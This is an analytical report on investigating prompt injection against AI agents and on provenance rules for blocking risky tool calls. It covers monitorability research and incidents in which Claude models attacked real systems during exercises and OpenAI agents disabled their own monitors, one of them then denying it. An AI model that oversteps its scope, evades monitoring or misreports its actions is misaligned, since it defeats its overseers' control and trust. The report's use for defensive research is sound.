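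Cutting the log at the last user request removes nearly all of the 9,000 ordinary calls, so the task was easier than it sounds. In another test, a language model that went through the whole history instead was almost as accurate (89% compared with 91%), but it took 31% more time and used 51% more tokens. Separating good calls from bad ones within a single run is harder.

In further tests on the same sample, injection-point accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked calls by their order in time instead of by the agent's reasoning. It fell to 64% when they kept the reasoning but had a language model judge directly whether each step matched the request. A careful account of what the user had authorised therefore improved accuracy more than the agent's account of its own decisions did, which is good evidence that an explanation requires authorisation rules.

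Every log in the main experiment contained a successful attack, which is an important limitation. On 100 logs without one, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). The tests didn't include a full trace of those logs, so they don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify a harmless web page as the source of an attack after an ordinary mistake.

### Three things the method takes for granted

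AgentTracer works only after someone has found the bad event. A deleted file is easy to notice, but the payment to 9082 looks like any other until Marlow complains that its invoice is still unpaid.

The method also assumes that the attacker cannot change the log or the user's request. In the GitHub example, the agent cleared its own memory, so the evidence would survive only if the software kept the log where the agent couldn't reach it. Ideally, the log would also have the signatures and hash chains that supporters of complete records recommend.

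The third assumption is that the log contains the agent's reasoning. If it doesn't, AgentTracer has to fall back on the order of the calls, with the loss of accuracy just described. Even logged reasoning may be inaccurate. AgentTracer matches every step it extracts to a call that really happened, which removes plans the agent never carried out but not false reasons for real actions. If the agent wrote, "I'll take the account number from the invoice, as usual," the graph would show an edge from the invoice to the payment and leave out the note.

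### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

Researchers can test for this by changing an input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the input. Yao and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and others. Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). This pushed models towards (A) on the next question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

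For the Marlow note, the possible results are:

| | Reasoning mentions the note | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note, the agent pays 4417 | The reasoning named a real influence | The reasoning left out a real influence |
| Without the note, the agent still pays 9082 | The reasoning named something that made no difference | The note probably played no part |

In a related test, TracLLM had Llama 3.1 8B cite the passages that supported its answer. Planted passages made up 61% to 74% of the citations when false facts had produced the answer, but only 21% to 25% when planted instructions had. The wording of the request may explain part of the difference, because an instruction to give a certain answer doesn't support that answer, and a model could reasonably leave it out. Still, an investigator who relied on the citations in the cases with planted instructions would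 mostly have looked at the wrong passages. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

By mid-2025, many researchers saw written reasoning as a valuable but temporary source of evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it offered a unique chance to detect an intention to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a standard set of tests of monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The tests are of three types. Intervention tests change an input and check whether a reader of the reasoning can detect the effect. The second type checks whether the reasoning reveals how the model solved a problem, and the third checks whether it reveals some property of the output, such as cheating on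 a test.

Intervention tests come closest to what the firm needs, but their results vary randomly, like those of any other rerun. When the team released most of its test data in April 2026, it added a filter for cases where the apparent effect of the change was mostly noise (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

More recent work has focused on whether models can leave things out of their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot use it to mislead an investigator. Among open models, control improved somewhat with size but declined with further training after the first stage.

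By November, the findings were less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the same ability to control reasoning, and also the ability to solve problems without writing reasoning down. Models that predict text better after pretraining, their initial training, are also better at working without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

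The first of these abilities is more worrying for an investigator, because a model that can make a choice without writing anything may leave out a note that affected it, with no intention of hiding the note. If the model needed to write out each step, it would probably mention the note. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that models consistently gain more of this ability as they get better at predicting text.

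These measures are indirect, and OpenAI calls them "imperfect proxies". Neither shows how often an agent's reasoning omits the input that determined its action. An investigator can conclude that the risk is growing but cannot estimate the error rate for a particular log.

OpenAI's system card for its released model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 post). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their findings come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models.

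The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor were given this training, and it helped in each case. It also made reasoning and outputs more consistent. This is encouraging for predicting or detecting bad behaviour, but less useful for finding the cause. For example, "I will pay account 9082, which is on the invoice" is fully informative about the payment but omits the note.

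### Why a compromised agent's account is weak evidence

If an attacker's text was in the context when the agent acted, it was probably also there when the agent explained itself. The same email that supplied a false account number could tell the agent to write that it had checked the directory. Attackers in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues often kept any mention of harmful actions out of the agent's final reply. Wang and colleagues found that planted instructions could make a model cite the wrong passages. An attacker may also be able to influence the reasoning itself, since Ye and colleagues showed that models can treat outside text as their own reasoning if it is written in the right style.

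An explanation the agent gives afterwards is worse evidence than the reasoning in the log. Suppose finance staff ask the agent the next day why it paid 9082. The model reads whatever remains of the conversation and writes a plausible answer. It has no other memory of its earlier processing, so the answer is only an interpretation of the log, and the forged email may still be in the context when the model answers. The original reasoning was in the context when the model produced the payment, so it could have affected the payment.

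### What the reasoning can still contribute

An agent's written reasoning helps investigators decide where to look. In the AgentTracer tests, using it raised the accuracy of identifying the injection point by 17 percentage points, which would be unlikely if the reasoning were usually misleading. However, the attacks came from benchmarks that test whether attackers can hijack an agent, and Yao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who expected an investigation and planted false reasons. Such an attacker might reduce the benefit considerably.

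The agent's reasoning can also help someone notice the bad event, which AgentTracer cannot do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at finding misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A reviewer who read "The new bank details conflict with the directory, but the note tells me to ignore it" could have stopped the payment to 9082, even though the call looked normal.

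The firm can check some statements in the reasoning against the log. If the agent wrote that the directory had no entry for Marlow, but the log shows that the directory returned 4417, the agent was wrong about what it had read. This gives the investigator a specific step to examine, although it doesn't explain why the agent was wrong.

If the log can't confirm a statement in the agent's reasoning, the firm should rerun the task with an input removed. If the agent wrote that it was following the old note, the firm knows to remove the note first. If the reasoning never mentions the note, the firm should still try removing it, because the omission is poor evidence that the note had no effect.

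## Can investigators tell an injected agent from one that erred?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers knew why the agent misbehaved because they had arranged it. Investigators of a real incident must consider at least four possible causes. Someone may have planted text for the agent to read. The instructions from the user or the operator may have been ambiguous or false. Someone may have misconfigured the environment, for example by leaving the agent with access it was not meant to have. Or the agent may have had all the information it needed and used it badly. Real cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well investigators can use records to tell these causes apart.

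### EchoLeak, where the attackers were researchers

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it and published their account in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An outsider could email planted instructions to an employee, and Copilot could then disclose company data without the employee clicking on anything.

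The researchers knew that planted text was a cause because they had written it themselves. They also blamed Copilot's design, which let a stranger's email influence a system that could read the employee's private files. Both explanations are correct, since the attack needed both the planted text and access to those files.

It is harder to know whether anyone else used the flaw before the fix. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, but customers had little to check that statement against, because Microsoft ran the service and held most of the evidence, and Copilot's audit log could at that time omit files the assistant had read.

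### Claude's break-ins and a diagnosis that changed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, gave them access.

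Anthropic had very full records of runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, including each model's tool calls, their results and its written reasoning, but finding the incidents in them was difficult. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in that set while gathering material for METR, an outside research group. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

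Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave an explanation that was wrong, or at least incomplete. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had apparently attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. Much of the models' written reasoning supported this. In September, Anthropic conceded that it had been too quick to treat the models' statements as proof of what they believed. It still named a configuration error as the proximate cause, but also faulted the models for biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless determination to finish the task.

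The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that outside companies' systems then installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the run led it to interpret that evidence differently.

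Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs in the context that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Its stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of what it did. Belief still mattered at the extreme, because a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route in every replay. (In 22% of those replays, it went looking for a simulated way to do the same thing.)

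A second incident had a different explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. Anthropic changed one thing at a time in the transcript and counted how often the model still acted on the company's site:

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the site |
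|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This case shows what counterfactual tests can add to a complete log. The log showed that the model had identified the company as real, and an investigator might have expected more proof of that to stop it. The replays suggest that the model was instead relying on an untested assumption about permission. Some actions remained despite the notice, mostly reads of public pages or user data.

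In a third incident, an unreleased research model stopped attacking a company after recognising the company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript alone suggests that the model made a mistake and then showed good judgement, but its stopping so soon may have been luck. A model with a small chance of stopping at each step could also have stopped later, however.

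The instructions also contributed. None of the four prompts said which systems were in scope. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. When the research model was told in other replays that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. The model tried seven more times before the run ended.

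These incidents are hard to explain from the sources of the agent's inputs alone. The operator, which most schemes treat as the most trusted source, wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The evidence against this came from websites and other tool results, which the same schemes treat as untrusted. Even if every input had been labeled correctly, the model would still have had good reason to believe the untrusted sources over the operator.

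Written reasoning also misled one of the safeguards Anthropic tested afterwards. A monitor that reads transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led it to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic could not explain why Mythos 5 reasoned so badly. It found milder forms of the same bias in training, but they did not increase as training went on. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, and it likely contributed to the problem by releasing the one trained without certain exercises that teach a model to accept a legitimate obstacle. It now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake.

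The replays have limits too. They began partway through a run, so the model might have kept misbehaving because its earlier misbehaviour was still in the context. Language models simulated some of the tool results and graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity also found weak signs that the model had unspoken doubts about the simulation, but the company considers this evidence inconclusive. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is a little surprising after July, when Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise.

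Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR access to staff and to further transcripts, initially for eight weeks. But readers cannot easily repeat the replays, because the models in the exercises ran without the safeguards the released versions have.

### OpenAI's agents and the missing monitors

OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 began with ordinary coding jobs inside the company. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October while fixing a testing system. Its instructions had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says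 Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

OpenAI investigated both cases itself. It knew what the agents had been told and what they had changed, and it knew that the denial was false. It still had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have had some tendency to avoid being monitored. Nobody has suggested that an attacker planted anything.

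The first case could be innocent. If the alerts went out through the chat app, an agent told to send no messages there might switch them off to comply. OpenAI could rerun the task with a clearer instruction, such as "send no messages, but leave the alerts on". If the alerts then stayed on, the vague wording would have played a part. But this would not show whether the agent had misread the original instruction or used it as an excuse, because the clearer wording would also remove the excuse.

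OpenAI could run a better test by replacing the security alerts with equally noisy notices unrelated to oversight, such as those sent when a build finishes. An overzealous agent should switch off both about equally often, whereas an agent that avoids monitoring should switch off the alerts more often. The same comparison would work for the second case, using a monitor and another component that the agent might lose while copying code. Both tests would need many runs, and an agent that recognised a test might behave differently in it.

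ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial. A log can prove that the agent's statement was false, but it can't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because an agent that had lost track of one deletion among many edits might write the same sentence. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which makes a one-off slip less likely but is compatible with both of the remaining explanations.

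### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance investigated and published an initial account on 3 November. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) report that the hackers deceived staff with a fake job interview and used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

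In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. On 20 October, the attacker used the company's AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. In Segal's view, none of the other steps required a model, and this is the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI.

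People have called the tool "hijacked", which could mean at least two things. The attacker may have planted text for the tool to read, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or the attacker may have taken over an engineer's account and given the tool orders directly. The tool's records would then show requests from an apparently authorised user, and the failure would be in identity security. Segal's description fits both. To tell which happened, investigators would need the tool's context at the time and a record of who was logged in. Binance is the most likely to have these.

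Cabral reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. That is sensible after a theft, but an investigator trying to rerun the tool's decisions would need a copy of the systems from before the rebuild.

Segal also points out a weakness in the evidence that better logging would not fix. An employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to job-hunting on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. Where it does happen, the investigation starts late, and the first event in the chain may survive only in someone's memory. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports.

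### Injections in the wild

Outside tests, the people behind the best-documented injections barely hid their identities. The papers in which Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers carried their authors' names, and the memory-planting prompts that Microsoft collected promoted the companies behind them. In both cases somebody had planted the text, and investigators could say who stood to benefit. But finding an instruction doesn't show that a model obeyed it. Nobody can tell from the papers alone whether a hidden line improved a review.

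Investigators usually confirm an injection by finding the injected text, so they are unlikely to confirm one whose source they can't trace. Suppose Unit 42's demonstration on the travel assistant had been a real attack, and the web page had disappeared before anyone noticed the leak. If the company had kept only the log of the later session, it would have seen the assistant send a customer's details to an unfamiliar server, acting on its own memory. The company might well have recorded this as a model error. The AI tool at Binance is the closest real example here, since the published descriptions establish misuse but not whether planted text was involved.

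The public record is a biased sample because some injections that leave no text behind probably get counted as mistakes. Mistakes can also get counted as injections, because a company that finds a suspicious line in an email may stop investigating, even if its agent would have made the same mistake without it.

### Several causes of one action

| Case | Who held the main evidence | Causes named | What stayed unexplained |
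|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security for its own attack, Microsoft for the service | Planted text and Copilot's design | Whether customers could verify that nobody had used it |
| Claude's break-ins | Anthropic, which gave METR access | Misconfiguration, biased reasoning and recklessness | Why Mythos 5 reasoned so badly |
| OpenAI's monitors | OpenAI | None settled | Whether the agents were overzealous or avoiding oversight |
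| Binance | Binance | Deceived staff and misuse of an internal AI tool | Whether the tool read planted text or took direct orders |

The records were most useful for establishing what the agents did. They confirmed causes more often than they ruled them out, partly because the four causes are not mutually exclusive. An incident usually requires several conditions at once, and removing any one of them would have prevented it.

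The Opus 4.7 incident is the clearest example of an incident with several causes. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration was a cause. A note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the attack in every replay, so the lack of clear instructions was also a cause. The choice of model mattered too, because when Anthropic put other models at the point where Opus 4.7 first found the company, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to take the next step about 82% of the time, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.7. All three factors can be causes at once, so their shares of blame need not add up to 100%.

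Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traces all four incidents to one root cause, the misconfiguration. That is right in that fixing it would have prevented all four. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One more incident under different conditions isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a correctly configured network would have hidden the model's poor judgement without correcting it.

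What people call "the" cause of an incident depends partly on what they expected to go right. Someone who assumes that agents will sometimes misbehave blames the open network, which was supposed to contain them, while someone who assumes that networks will sometimes be open blames the agent.

The explanation offered also depends on who is speaking. A developer has reason to prefer a configuration fault to a defect in a model it sells. Anthropic's July diagnosis leaned that way, though the company deserves credit for withdrawing it and publishing evidence against its own model. The partner that built the test environment could fairly reply that an open connection does not require a model to attack anyone. A company whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered has little reason to favor either explanation, since neither fault was its own.

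The accounts of the Binance theft divide in a similar way. *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes Changpeng Zhao, who founded the exchange, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he made a similar point at the Oxford Union. Zhao's explanation emphasizes the attackers and a problem that every exchange shares. Segal, whose company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, emphasizes Binance's own tools. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees for "vibe coding", which means having AI write software with little review. All three explanations could be partly true, and each points to a different remedy.

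Parties can blame different causes without acting in bad faith, because each tends to investigate the parts of the system it can see and change. An operator can reconfigure a network in an afternoon but can't retrain the model. A victim with only its own server logs can establish that something entered and what it touched. It can't rerun the agent with the operator's false statement removed, or with a different model, so it can't test explanations that blame another party.

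OpenAI was the developer, operator and injured party, so no other party had both the evidence and a reason to argue for a different cause. Dividing the evidence among several parties can be just as unhelpful. If the Marlow payment led to a dispute, the firm would have the directory and the email, the company hosting the model might have the only copy of the version that made the decision, and Marlow would know whether account 9082 was its own. Each could accurately describe its own part, but none could show alone whether the agent had been deceived or had chosen badly.

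## When should provenance block an action?

An investigation can take weeks, but software that blocks payments has to decide within seconds, using only the information available before the call runs. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed using provenance in such decisions. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlines a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

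### NIST's concept paper and what followed

The paper lists five areas that the project might explore:

| Area | What NIST would explore | The corresponding fact about the Marlow payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | How software can tell agents from people | The firm's agent made the payment, not an employee |
| Authorization | How to grant an agent rights and enforce them | The agent may pay suppliers |
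| Access delegation | How to link an agent to the user it acts for | A particular employee asked for the payment |
| Logging and transparency | How to link each action to the agent that took it | The agent sent £4,200 to 9082 |
| Tracking data flows | How to keep the provenance of prompts and data | The number 9082 came from an email |

The fifth area is meant to support "risk determinations and policy decisions" about what an agent does next. It is also the least supported, because the standards the paper names, such as OAuth for granting access and SPIFFE for identifying software, mostly serve the other four. None of them records that an account number came from an email.

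The project would cover agents that an organisation runs on systems it controls. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside parties, language models used alone, and systems that only retrieve documents for a model. The Marlow payment is within scope because the agent belongs to the firm, even though the email does not. Booth and colleagues also invited suggestions for preventing prompt injection and limiting the damage from successful attacks.

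*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses. In August NIST published a post based on these responses, *Back to the Future*, about familiar mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. People share their own passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in files, and grant far more access than a task needs. The post does not discuss the provenance of prompts or data. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting access tokens, and in October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

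The project has not started. NCCoE's page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis and lists a draft project description among the future steps. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) NIST therefore has no rule yet for when provenance should block a call.

### The parts of a policy decision

Security engineers usually have one component, the policy decision point, decide whether to permit an action and another, the policy enforcement point, enforce that decision. In CaMeL, for example, small Python functions make the decision and the interpreter enforces it. NIST's August post mentions AuthZEN, a standard interface that lets software use decision and enforcement points outside the agent.

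The enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools. It needs the exact call, with every argument filled in, and a decision that applies only to that call. If the firm's software approved "a payment to Marlow" and let the agent add the account number afterwards, the approval would not prevent the money from going to the wrong account. The enforcement point also has to be the only route to the payment system, and it should refuse payments when the decision point does not respond.

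The decision point needs more facts:

| Fact | Who or what supplies it | For the Marlow payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting, and for whom | The identity system | The firm's agent, for an employee |
| What the call would do | The call | Send £4,200 to 9082 |
| Where each argument came from | Source labels | Amount and account from the email |
| Which sources may settle each argument | The firm's rules | Account from the directory only |
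| How hard the action is to undo, and what delay costs | Whoever owns the tool | Hard to undo, cheap to delay |

Of these facts, the agent's own model should supply only the call, since a hijacked model could misreport the rest. The last row is the easiest to leave out. Given the same evidence, most of the defences tested so far return the same verdict for a payment as for a calendar lookup.

The answer also need not be yes or no. The decision point can ask a person, or let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

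### What each kind of evidence justifies

Suppose that after opening the invoice email, the agent makes two tool calls. One pays account 9082, and the other searches the firm's mailbox for earlier invoices from Marlow.

| Evidence | Payment to 9082 | Search of the firm's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature on the email | Too weak to allow the payment | Allow |
| A taint label on the call | Compare the number with the directory | Allow |
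| A failed counterfactual test: the agent drops the call when software weakens the outside text | Hold the payment and phone Marlow | Allow, and note it in the log |
| A breach of source authority | Refuse 9082 | None, because no rule restricts the search |

The firm learns more from a missing signature than from a valid one. If Marlow signs all its invoices and this one is unsigned, the firm should hold the payment. A valid signature would show only that the email came from whoever controls Marlow's key.

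The taint label covers nearly everything the agent does after reading the email, so it justifies only a closer check of a consequential argument, such as the account number.

Failing a counterfactual test is better evidence that outside text steered the agent, but a single rerun can be misleading, so a failure justifies delaying the payment more than refusing it. Passing the test is a poor reason to allow the payment, because altered digits are still there after the rewriting.

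The strongest ground for refusing an action is that it relies on data from a source that wasn't authorized to supply it, because the software doesn't have to guess what caused the action or whether an attacker was involved. The software will sometimes refuse a genuine new account, but the firm accepted that when it wrote the rule.

None of this evidence is a good reason to block the search, which changes nothing and sends nothing outside the firm. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case where a guard made this mistake. The user asked for the actions listed in an email from David Smith. The agent had already read a calendar entry with a planted instruction to export files to an outside address. When the agent then searched for Smith's email, a safety model called TS-Guard blocked the search. A web search would deserve more care, because the query leaves the firm and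 can carry data with it.

Reversibility and the cost of delay can be put into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the call is harmful, L the loss that holding it would prevent, and C the cost of holding an honest call:

```
hold the call if    p × L  >  (1 − p) × C

that is, if         p  >  C / (C + L)
```

Here are some invented but plausible figures, assuming that a phone call to Marlow would expose a fraud:

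| Call | C | L | Hold if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, with no chance of recovering the money | £20 | £4,200 | 0.5% |
| Payment, if the bank could recover £3,780 | £20 | £420 | 4.5% |
| Payment with no recovery, if delay adds a £300 late charge | £320 | £4,200 | 7.1% |
| Mailbox search | £1 | £0.05 | 95% |

The firm should hold an irreversible payment on quite slight suspicion, but it would need near certainty to justify stopping the search.

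### Why most alarms would be false

The firm must know p to use this rule, and it can't get p from a detector's accuracy alone. Suppose the firm's agents make 100,000 tool calls, and attackers injected 100 of them. The detector catches 93.5% of the injected calls, the share of real cases that NeuroTaint found on TaintBench. Assume it also wrongly flags 2% of the other calls.

```
real alarms     =  0.935 × 100      =     93.5
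false alarms    =  0.02  × 99,900   =  1,998
all alarms      =                      2,091.5

share real      =  93.5 ÷ 2,091.5   =  4.5%
```

About 2,090 calls raise an alarm, and more than 95% of those alarms are false, even though the detector is not especially bad. Legitimate calls outnumber injected ones by 999 to one, so a small false-positive rate produces far more alarms than a high detection rate does.

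The 2% is an assumption and may be too low. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16 of TaintBench's 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 8,090 alarms, of which 1.2% would be real. Some of those scenarios were difficult by design, so ordinary office traffic might produce fewer false alarms. But the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless call in a thousand for even half of its alarms to be real. The rate of injected calls is also an assumption, and a firm that attackers rarely target would see an even smaller share of real alarms.

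Blocking every flagged call would stop 1,998 legitimate calls and still let six or seven attacks through. Given the figures in the table, a 4.5% chance that an alarm is real justifies holding a payment that nobody can recover. Holding the payment roughly breaks even if the bank could recover most of the money, and isn't justified if the delay would bring a £300 charge. A 4.5% chance is far too low to justify stopping a search.

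These are averages over all flagged calls, and the firm usually knows more about a particular call. A flagged payment to an account that Marlow has used for years is much less likely to be fraudulent than one to an account that first appeared this morning.

### Asking a person, or narrowing permissions

Having a person review the 2,090 alarms would take about 70 hours at two minutes each, and the reviewer would click "allow" more than 95 times in every 100. In its August post, NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief who has someone's password floods them with login prompts until they approve one. A reviewer who has learned to approve everything adds delay but no protection. Their approval would also go into the log, where it could later make a bad payment look like a considered decision.

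The firm can raise the share of alarms that are real by checking only the calls that send money or data outside the firm. Suppose these make up 5,000 of the 100,000 calls and include 90 of the 100 injected ones. The same detector would then raise about 182 alarms, of which 84, or 46%, would be real. A reviewer who finds a real attack behind nearly half the alarms will probably keep reading them. The ten injected calls that go unchecked would send no money or data outside the firm, though some might still delete or alter something.

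What the reviewer sees also matters. SpruceID, a digital identity company, recommends in its comments on the concept paper that a request for extra permission should make sense without the rest of the run. For Marlow, "Allow payment?" would be useless. A better request would be "Pay £4,200 to 9082? This number comes from an email. The directory lists 4417." This version shows the reviewer where the number came from, which helps them judge the payment, and takes about five seconds to read. NIST's post mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves an agent's planned actions together instead of one at a time.

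The firm could also respond to an alarm by narrowing the agent's permissions for the rest of the task. After a flagged email, the agent might still read files, draft replies and pay accounts in the directory, but not pay new accounts or write to new addresses. This would greatly limit what a real attacker could do, while most honest tasks would continue without anyone noticing if the alarm was false. Because false alarms would disrupt so little work, the firm could narrow permissions automatically after all 2,090 alarms and have reviewers check only the calls that the narrower permissions block.

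### PROVISO: choosing between two actions

The main idea of PROVISO (Yan et al., October 2026) is that a controller should compare the agent's proposed action with an alternative instead of judging it alone. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but a line in the invoice redirects the payment to C, and the agent proposes to pay C. Blocking the payment would stop the theft but leave the invoice unpaid, so a controller that can choose to pay B does better than a filter that can only block.

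PROVISO sorts the material into four roles:

| Role | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Trusted material: the user's request, the operator's policy and the tool descriptions | The request to pay B |
| G | External material: whatever the agent reads while acting | The invoice |
| P₀ | The action the agent proposes | Pay C |
| P₁ | An alternative, which may be a refusal | Pay B |

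Anything the agent writes after reading external material counts as external too. An action is admissible if K permits its operation and target and either K or G supports its arguments. The invoice may therefore supply the amount but not the recipient.

PROVISO does not apply this principle as a fixed rule. It trains a small network on labelled examples to estimate how well each action would turn out, and then picks the better one:

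```
V(a)  =  expected outcome of action a, from 0 to 1

choose the action with the larger  V(a) − τ(a)
```

The outcome is a score for whether the result is safe and useful. The offset τ sets how much evidence the controller needs before it departs from the agent's proposal. Yan and colleagues chose τ using development data, which are examples for tuning a system before its final test. If refusal is the only alternative, the controller in effect blocks any call whose estimated probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold.

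The network processes the material twice. In the payment example, it can detect on the first pass that the recipient differs from the request, then search for the source of that recipient on the second. Yan and colleagues tested this on 4,096 simulated payments, a quarter of which involved files that conflicted with what the user had authorised. PROVISO made the correct payment 88.5% of the time, and 78.5% when they disabled the second pass over the material. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4% in both versions.

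They also compared PROVISO with existing defences on four tasks:

| Task and measure | PROVISO | A leading alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting malicious add-ons, F1 | 85.8 | 72.0 (SkillGate) |
| Spotting unsafe tool calls, F1 | 99.1 | 92.1 (TS-Guard) |
| Harmful requests: harmless tasks still completed | 80 of 80 | 35 of 80 (AGrail) |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 85.4% | 83.4% (SecAlign) |
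| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 0.28% | 3.46% (SecAlign) |

On AgentDojo, the controller chose between the agent's ordinary run and a recovery run that removes suspected instructions. The chosen run finished the user's task and defeated the attack in 2,147 of 2,516 cases. Always choosing the ordinary run would have achieved this in 2,066 cases, and always choosing the recovery run in 2,034. Choosing case by case was therefore only about three percentage points better than always choosing the ordinary run.

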